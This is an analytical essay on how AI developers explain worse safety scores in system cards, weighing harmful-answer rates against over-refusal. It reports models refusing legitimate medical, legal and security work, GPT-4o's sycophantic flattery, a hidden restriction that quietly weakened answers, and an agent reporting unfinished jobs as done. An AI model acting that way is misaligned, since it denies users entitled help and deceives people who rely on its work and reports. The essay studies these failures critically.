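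The online test may have been too small to detect a change. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.1 card that bad answers in sensitive conversations are extremely rare and its pre-launch tests relatively small, so the estimates have wide error bars. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a bad answer about self-harm, and that GPT-5.3 Instant raised this rate by 36%, as it did on the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI would need about 1.4 million conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, according to the formula Kotawala gives. Grader errors would make the rise even harder to detect. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, false alarms outnumber real cases by ten to one, and the same rise increases the flagged total by only about 3%.

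The loss may also be real and confined to the hardest conversations. That would be some comfort with lewd jokes, where the average matters most. But with self-harm, a bad answer is likely to do the most damage in a long conversation that has already gone wrong, and an average over all users would hide such answers.

Another possibility is that the online test measures system-level safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI runs its offline tests without these safeguards. If it leaves them on for real users, they could catch the extra failures, and the product would be as safe as before even though the model was less safe. The remaining possibility is that the offline test is wrong, because its prompts are unrepresentative or its grader marks down the new model's style. OpenAI promised in March to investigate the disparity between the two kinds of test and repeated the promise in May and August.

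OpenAI now has a third kind of evidence for its larger models, a simulation described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. This avoids waiting for real users and covers ordinary requests as well as hard ones, but it can't capture how users would have reacted to the new model's earlier answers.

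The simulation and the Production Benchmarks gave different results for gore and sexual content. Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on hard gore prompts, 0.708 against 0.800, but the simulation showed no significant change. On hard sexual prompts, Sol scored slightly higher, 0.948 against 0.944, but the simulation predicted that violations in ordinary use would rise from 0.05% of answers to 0.07%, or 20,000 more in every 100 million answers. OpenAI judged that this rise did not materially change the model's risk because the rate was still low. The rise could also be due to chance, since OpenAI used a lenient threshold for significance and did not correct for testing many categories.

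A developer that cites online evidence to dispute a bad offline score should also accept online evidence when it is bad and the offline score is good. OpenAI did at least publish the unfavourable figure in this case.

### From GPT-6 Astra on, over-refusal has its own chart

None of the cards from GPT-5.1 Instant to the August update reports an over-refusal rate alongside the harm scores, although OpenAI advertised fewer needless refusals at least once in that time. But in September 2026, with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published what it calls a Safety Pareto chart, which plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra did better than the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models on both. OpenAI also reported that Astra adds fewer needless or judgemental caveats, an improvement it had promised for GPT-5.3 Instant without publishing a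 measurement.

At the same time, OpenAI renamed the harm score from "not_unsafe" to "safe completion rate", after the training method that grades answers instead of requests. The score now covers a model's actions as well as its words.

Astra's refusal threshold also varies by user. OpenAI trained the model to become more cautious with users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk, and to refuse them a wider range of dual-use requests. This shifts much of the burden of caution from ordinary users to flagged ones, including those flagged by mistake.

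The latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost some refusals during development, which an outside organization found before release. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, describes the finding in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In October, OpenAI gave it an early variant with the system-level biological classifiers switched off. On a test of requests for help evading biosecurity screening, the variant rarely refused, unlike the corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The new variant refused every request on the test, eleven days before the public release.

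Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the loss in the underlying model. OpenAI treated the loss as something to repair. To find out whether the repair made the model less useful to legitimate biologists, someone would have to ask both variants harmless questions about the same subject.

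## What did Claude Fable 5.1 gain for its lower harmlessness score?

Claude Fable 5.1 gained almost nothing that Anthropic's over-refusal test could detect. When Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026, it published both error rates for it and for its predecessor, Fable 5, covering the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Google and OpenAI gave no such pair of rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash or the ChatGPT Instant models. These are the results through the API, without a system prompt:

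| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response (higher is better) | 96.94% | 94.67% | −2.27 |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 0.01% | 0% | −0.01 |

Given 10,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, Fable 5.1 would give 227 more harmful answers than Fable 5 and refuse one fewer harmless request. The rise in harmful answers, from 3.06% to 5.33%, is well outside Anthropic's margins of error. The fall in over-refusal is smaller than the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which refused 0.03% of the harmless requests. Those two should be the same model in these tests, because Mythos 5 differs from Fable 5 only in having looser safeguards, and Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards.

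The extra harmful answers therefore did not come with a measured reduction in over-refusal, and Anthropic did not claim that they did. Its summary mentions the rare over-refusals and the worse handling of harmful requests in one sentence, so a reader might infer a trade-off, but Anthropic explains the decline differently.

### Refusing the dose, then explaining the injection

Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with its previous release, Opus 5, which responded harmlessly to 96.34% of the harmful requests. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, and less of it came from requests about disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail, presented as harm reduction. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use,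 but the grader flagged them for the procedural detail. Anthropic grades conservatively so that it sees a wider variety of possible failures.

If most of the 1.67-point gap comes from illegal substances, one of 16 topics, and each topic has the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on that topic would be at least 13 points below Opus 5's. The card has separate tables for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating, but not for illegal substances.

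Conservative grading can't explain the gap by itself, because it applied to every model in the table. It matters only if Fable 5.1 gives more answers that a strict grader would flag and a lenient one would pass. Anthropic's description suggests that it does. If so, the model's behaviour did change, but it is still unclear how bad the change was.

Anthropic's breakdown also concerns Opus 5, while the fall from Fable 5 was larger. For three topics, the card allows a direct comparison between the two Fable models on the API:

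| | Harmful answers, Fable 5 | Harmful answers, Fable 5.1 | Harmless requests refused, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | 2.12% | 4.31% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.66% | 0.70% | 0% |
| Child safety | 0% | 0.10% | 0% |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about disordered eating twice as often as Fable 5, although Fable 5 hadn't been over-refusing on that topic. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as comparable to Mythos 5 there, which is generous, since Mythos 5 had the same 2.12% rate of harmful answers as Fable 5 and its margin of error doesn't overlap with Fable 5.1's.

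A habit of giving drug users harm-reduction advice doesn't explain the weaknesses that Anthropic found in long conversations. The model did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, though Anthropic's policy experts judged the two comparable in most policy areas and found that it still refused the most clearly harmful requests. They noticed that it sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist once the user had presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. These lapses suggest that the model is a little easier to persuade.

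### A benefit that the tests would count as harm

The drug answers could still have done some good. A person who is going to inject a drug anyway is better off knowing how to avoid an infection, which is why needle exchanges give such advice. Anthropic includes the injection question among the harmful requests in its test, so practical detail in the answer can only count against the model. The over-refusal test doesn't measure that benefit either, because it uses a separate set of requests that Anthropic considers appropriate to answer.

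That set also seems easy. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of its prompts, while *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that it refused 6.2% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Fable 5.1 may have become more willing to answer requests that are harder to recognize as harmless, but the easier set wouldn't show this because Fable 5.1's predecessor already scored almost perfectly on it.

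Anthropic's own instructions to Claude suggest that the company did not want the drug answers. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps and found a new paragraph on illegal substances for Fable 5.1. Under it, Claude should give life-saving information, such as overdose signs and dangerous interactions, but decline "any specific protocols for dosing, timing, administration, or combinations". Claude can direct the user to established harm-reduction sites instead. Describing how to make an injection safer could easily count as a protocol for administration. Anthropic would have had little reason to add this rule for the launch if it had decided that such answers were helpful.

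The rule applies only to Anthropic's own apps, and a business that runs an addiction service might want the fuller answers. Anthropic could ask drug workers to rate the flagged answers for both danger and usefulness. Until someone does this, the harm-reduction defence is plausible but untested for some of the drug answers. It barely applies to the doubling for disordered eating.

The problem appeared both before and after Fable 5.1. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added illegal substances to its tests for that model, which scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6 overall. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen past releases refuse a request and then add detail. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal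 substances. Opus 5.5 also rarely over-refused.

### One system prompt removed nine-tenths of the harmful answers

Anthropic ran the same tests with Claude.ai's system prompt. This works as a natural experiment, because the model stays the same and the main thing that changes is the prompt. Lower is better in every column:

| | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
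|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

All four models on Claude.ai gave fewer harmful answers and over-refused more, as they would if the prompt had lowered the threshold for refusing. The bell-curve calculation is roughly consistent with this for the two models whose rates are furthest from zero, because their d′ changes little. Opus 5's d′ is 4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it, and Sonnet 5's is 4.4 without it and 4.6 with it.

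With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the prompt prevented about 14 harmful answers from Fable 5.1 for every harmless request it caused the model to refuse. For the other models, the ratio was between three and six. The new drugs paragraph may account for some of this advantage, since it addresses the topic where Fable 5.1 did worst. A specific rule can also make an answer safer without a refusal, for example by having the model keep the overdose advice and leave out the dosing.

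The comparison between models depends on the prompt too. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than Opus 5, but on Claude.ai it gave a third as many as Opus 5. Also on Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many harmless requests as Fable 5.1 and still gave more harmful answers, so a different refusal threshold alone can't explain the gap between those two.

On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was as harmless as Fable 5 in these tests and refused fewer harmless requests, 0.34% compared with 0.59%. But Anthropic had changed the prompt as well as the model, so the prompt may explain the improvement. Running Fable 5 with Fable 5.1's prompt would separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

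Businesses that use the API without such a prompt get a version of Fable 5.1 that gave about 11 times as many harmful answers to the test's harmful requests as the version on Claude.ai. This was measured before any of the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations on the API and 94% on Claude.ai. That gap is too wide to be chance, but the API figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so it doesn't show a change from Fable 5's 58%.

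Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards. They can copy the published prompt, but this may not reproduce Claude.ai's results, because Willison found that Claude also follows instructions that Anthropic hasn't published. Anthropic had used the Claude.ai prompt this way before. It reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the prompt largely fixed the problem. A business that uses the API without writing its own prompt doesn't get these fixes.

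Leaving out the prompt reduces Fable 5.1's over-refusal by 0.34 points but increases its harmful answers by 4.86 points. A service for toxicologists might reasonably accept that trade-off, but a homework app probably shouldn't. The trade-off doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 does worse than Fable 5 when neither has a prompt.

### Why d′ can't compare the two Fable models

The statistic d′ is meant to measure how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. How Fable 5.1 compares with Fable 5 on d′ depends on how many harmless prompts Anthropic used, because Fable 5.1 refused none of them and the calculation therefore needs the standard correction for rates of zero. With 10,000 prompts, both models get a d′ of about 5.5. With 100,000, Fable 5.1 gets 6.0 and Fable 5 gets 5.6, even though Fable 5.1 gave 74% more harmful answers.

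The old trade-off curve is no more useful. If we take Fable 5's rates at face value, a higher threshold for refusing could have produced the whole rise in harmful answers while cutting over-refusal from 0.01% to about 0.0035%. That would be around 350 extra harmful answers for each extra harmless request answered. A threshold shift may have caused the loss, but it would have been a terrible trade. The estimate also depends on the far tails of two bell curves, and a small error in their assumed shape would change it completely.

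Anthropic's two tests also don't measure the same decision. The test on harmless requests counts how often the model declines to engage, while the test on harmful requests counts a safe redirection as harmless even if the model never refuses. In many of its failures, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then supplied flagged detail. A d′ calculation can't represent an answer that both refuses and helps.

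### When Anthropic accepted more refusals on purpose

Anthropic had made a much clearer trade-off, in the opposite direction, when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It added classifiers that detect risky requests, mainly about cybersecurity and biology, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

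Some users met far more refusals than others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, including science questions that the safeguards had flagged as cybersecurity or biology. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure, because most sessions have nothing to do with either subject. Anthropic ran its over-refusal tests without the classifiers, so the model's official over-refusal rate of 0.01% doesn't include these blocks, and a biologist could still be refused constantly.

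Anthropic later relaxed some of these restrictions. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). With Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but kept blocking the same work on compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. It expected far fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. It still chose a wider safety margin than for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is more capable at hacking, and acknowledged that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses.

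The performance lost for that margin is unusually easy to measure, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model under different safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, though the tasks didn't involve hacking. The safeguards can also introduce a safety risk. In Anthropic's attack tests, paddo adds, every successful attack was on the weaker model that takes over when the safeguards trigger.

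Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model released in November, and expanded programmes for organizations to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the safeguards are still the only difference between the two models.

Opus 5.5 seems to show the ordinary trade-off when it works as an agent without the classifiers. Anthropic reported that, of the models compared, it had the highest rate of helping with harmless and dual-use security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. A higher threshold for refusing would produce both results. A developer could plausibly say that Opus 5.5 refuses less in this setting in exchange for helping security workers more, because the results show that help. Fable 5.1's harmlessness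 score fell without a comparable gain on the harmless requests that Anthropic tested.

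## Does the explanation let real regressions pass as design choices?

It probably does at times, though what developers publish is too thin to show how often. The charge against them has four steps:

1. Developers usually explain a worse safety score after they have seen it.
2. Readers rarely get the figures they would need to check the explanation.
3. A developer gains by calling a failure a choice.
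4. Developers will therefore present some failures as choices.

A developer can present a real regression as a design choice without lying. A team that has spent months reducing refusals and then finds more harmful answers will naturally assume that the drop in refusals caused them, even when the cause was a gap in the training data.

### How well the premises hold

Developers publish system cards after testing, so any explanation in a card comes after the results. That matters less if the developer had already stated its goal and how much worse a safety score it would accept. Before Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google had said only that over-refusal was a problem.

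Developers sometimes warn in advance that a model will refuse more requests, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Warnings like these make a company look careful, whereas announcing more harmful answers would make it look reckless.

The complaint about missing figures was largely fair in 2025, but it is less fair now that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish some measure of how their models respond to harmless requests.

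A developer can benefit from calling a worse safety score a design choice, because it then only has to justify the result instead of fixing the model and perhaps delaying its release. But the developers in the cases covered here seldom did this outright. Google came closest to calling the loss a trade-off, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly gave other explanations. More often, a developer mentions fewer refusals near a worse score and lets readers connect the two, which gives it much of the benefit of the excuse without making a claim it can be held to.

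The more freely a developer explains regressions as trade-offs, the less each explicit explanation should persuade a reader. Suppose that six of a company's ten regressions are real trade-offs and four are failures. If the company calls all ten trade-offs, a reader should put the chance that any one of them is real at 60%, the same as without the explanation. If it gives that explanation for only the six real trade-offs and one of the failures, the chance that the explanation is true rises to 86%. A developer's explanations are therefore more believable if it sometimes admits to a plain failure.

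### Costs that developers aimed at, foresaw or found late

Whether a worse score was a choice depends on what the developer knew and when. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a restriction intended to make some answers less useful. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the system card disclosed the restriction. When the model detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it would weaken its answers without telling the user.

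Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected to block many harmless queries, and wrote that "we chose to make this tradeoff" because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Outsiders can disagree with that judgement, but they know what Anthropic decided and why.

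Suppose a developer learns a week before launch that harmful answers about fraud have doubled, and releases the model anyway to avoid a delay. The developer chose to keep the release date, but the increase in harmful answers is still an unintended defect, however good the reasons for not waiting. Calling it a design choice would wrongly suggest that users got better behaviour in return.

### The GPT-4o rollback

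In April 2025, OpenAI shipped a regression as an improvement and withdrew it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

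Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against a few people's impressions. It relied on the results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

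OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the company did not intend this result. It had a warning but discounted it because users approved of the model.

That approval was weak evidence that the update was worthwhile. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks in its user tests, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Users could also judge only what they saw. Someone who likes being told that quitting a job on impulse would be brave may click thumbs-up long before finding out whether quitting was a good decision. User ratings have the same limitation when a new model refuses less. They are good evidence that people dislike refusals, but they don't measure harm to people outside the test, such as the victims of a fraudster who was satisfied with the model's advice.

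OpenAI promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions, even when user tests look good, and to publish known limitations with each update. It also called the episode a mistake, which counts against the charge that developers present failures as choices. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had been vaguer, noting that attempts to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects". But this failure was unusually easy to notice, because any of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users could see the flattery. Hardly anyone would notice if the share of harmful answers to difficult requests rose from 5% to 7%.

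### A choice is something critics can hold against a developer

Calling a drawback deliberate can be more damaging than admitting a mistake. Anthropic estimated that its hidden restriction on AI research would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it disclosed the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Goldman describes a backlash that began within hours and included former employees and safety researchers who usually side with the company. One critic called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic then decided to make the restriction visible to users, and a spokesperson apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." If a bug had weakened the answers, a promise to fix it might have been enough to satisfy critics.

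This is a good reply to the third premise, but it works best when the people harmed can tell what happened. AI researchers read system cards and have large audiences. A pensioner who loses money to a scam that a chatbot helped write doesn't know which model the scammer used, let alone that the previous version would have refused. A developer therefore risks little by calling a regression a design choice when the harms are mild, scattered and hard to trace.

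### What needless refusals cost

Developers can also reply that critics count only one kind of harm. People in medicine, law and security often have to discuss dangerous subjects, and several studies have measured how often models refuse their requests.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model before Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) asked small models to extract key information from the facts of Swiss criminal judgments. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live computer systems in a competition. *HealMed* (2026) and *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) cover more ordinary medical and mental-health questions.

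| Harmless requests | Model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases | Claude Fable 5 | 99.4% |
| Facts of criminal judgments, in English | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% |
| The same, when the user claims to work for a supreme court | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% |
| Cyber defence, all tasks | Three models from 2024 | 12.2% |
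| Cyber defence, making a system more secure | Three models from 2024 | 43.8% |
| Medical questions in nine languages | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| Mental-health conversations | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |

Fable 5's refusals had little to do with difficulty. It refused or wrongly answered 258 of the exam-style questions, and on 215 of those, GPT-5 and two older Claude models all gave the right answer. Among the rare-disease cases, it refused almost every case of an inherited metabolic disorder. Anthropic's documentation says that a weaker model takes over blocked queries, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of this in the 1,945 refusals they recorded through the API, so a doctor using the API would have had to go to another model.

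Models often refused more when users explained who they were. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorization or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. Removing those mentions from the same requests cut refusals to 13.7%. People also often claim authority falsely to get around refusals, so models may have learned to distrust such claims. But this much distrust is avoidable, since Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5% of the English court passages, whether or not the user claimed to work for a court.

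Sometimes people disagree about whether a refusal is needless. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Models gave usable advice in only 24.6% of 19,430 evaluations. They refused 59.6% of the time even when the request involved no knowledge that was dangerous in its own right. Whether those refusals were mistakes depends on whether the rule was in fact unjust, and a developer may reasonably not want its model to decide that.

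These problems are serious, and an average over all users hides them because they fall on particular professions. Reducing them does real good, but a developer still has to show that it has done so. If GPT-5.4 refuses six medical questions in 10,000, a successor can't justify many extra harmful answers by refusing fewer. Most of Fable 5's medical refusals appear to have come from a block separate from the model's own refusal behavior. Anthropic could loosen that block without making the model more likely to discuss self-harm, for example.

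### Who bears the costs

When a model refuses a request, the user usually knows it and can rephrase, complain or try a competitor. But someone defrauded with a model's help never agreed to the tradeoff and can't avoid the harm by choosing a stricter chatbot. Other harmful answers, such as those about self-harm or disordered eating, hurt the person who asked, who may be in no state to judge the advice.

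Refusals can hurt third parties too. If a model won't help secure a hospital's network, patients may suffer. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers, because attackers can use tools without safeguards. They also point out that an automated security agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job.

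Developers have a stronger commercial incentive to reduce refusals than to prevent harm to outsiders. A user who meets too many refusals may cancel a subscription, but most fraud victims aren't customers the developer could lose. So a developer's judgement that a worse safety score was worth accepting deserves the least trust when its customers benefit and the harm falls on other people.

### Could criticism end the candour?

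Most of the regressions in this debate are known only because developers reported them. If each one brings bad press, a company can report fewer scores or switch to easier tests. It can also report none, as Google did for three weeks after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The backlash over Fable 5 could also discourage disclosure, since critics learned of the hidden restriction from Anthropic's own system card.

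But critics also reward candour. The software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025), he wrote that he was "delighted" with the fuller account, which admitted to more mistakes, and compared it to a good engineering post-mortem. Developers deserve credit for publishing bad scores, though they can still be wrong about the cause. Critics would do better to ask for the missing figures than to attack a company every time a score falls.

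### What the law requires

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice clearly requires a developer to justify a worse score on everyday content harms such as hateful or sexual material.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

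The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A company might break this rule if it falsely described extra help with nerve agents as a trade-off, but a false explanation for a worse score on hate speech would fall outside it.

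The law also exempts statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so it wouldn't punish a reasonable, sincere mistake about the cause of a regression. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the late amendments, which also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, but it doesn't have to include ordinary harm scores or over-refusal rates.

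The EU text asks for much more detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers to send a report on each of their most advanced models to the EU's AI Office. The report has to cover:

- the topics on which the developer wants the model to refuse
- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, and an account of how the developer decided to proceed
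- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

An official with this report could check much of a trade-off explanation. The public usually could not, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also doesn't require an over-refusal rate. It requires developers to compare scores across versions of a model, but it's unclear whether this includes the previous model.

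The larger gap is in which risks the Code covers. It applies to "systemic" risks and names four that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Violent and hateful content, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images appear only among the examples that developers must consider when they look for further risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that hateful speech fails this condition, since much older models can write it. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* similarly reads the Code's rules on intended behaviour as covering only behaviour that matters to systemic risk.

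Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI for the safety and security chapter. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

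### What a developer should publish

For everyday harms, then, readers depend on what developers choose to disclose. To make a trade-off explanation checkable, a developer should publish at least:

1. Both models' rates of harmful answers and needless refusals for each topic, from the same prompts and grader, with the number of prompts. If the claimed benefit is instruction-following, it should give that score for harmless requests alone.
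2. The grader's error rates for each model, based on human checks of answers that it passed as well as answers that it flagged.
3. The number of serious violations by each model, with a definition of "serious" and a few randomly chosen examples.
4. What it meant to relax and how much extra harm it had agreed to accept, with the dates on which it decided this and first saw the worse score.
5. Which users get any safeguards that it relies on, and the same rates with those safeguards switched on.
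6. The same scores for a model from about a year earlier, because small losses can add up over several releases.

A developer can do all of this without releasing its test prompts, which would help attackers and spoil the test. It can remove dangerous details from the examples or show them to an outside reviewer. This should also take little new work, because a developer without the figures in the first item had little basis for calling the result a trade-off.

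The core of such a disclosure could fit in a paragraph. An imaginary developer might write that in March it decided to relax refusals in fiction and to accept harmful answers to up to 8% of harmful fiction requests. Harmful answers in fiction rose from 5% to 7%, and needless refusals fell from 10% to 4%. Harmful answers about fraud also rose, from 3% to 5%, with no fall in refusals. The developer had not intended the fraud increase, discovered it in May, released the model anyway and expects to fix it by July. Readers could then judge the change in fiction as a choice and the change in fraud as a defect.
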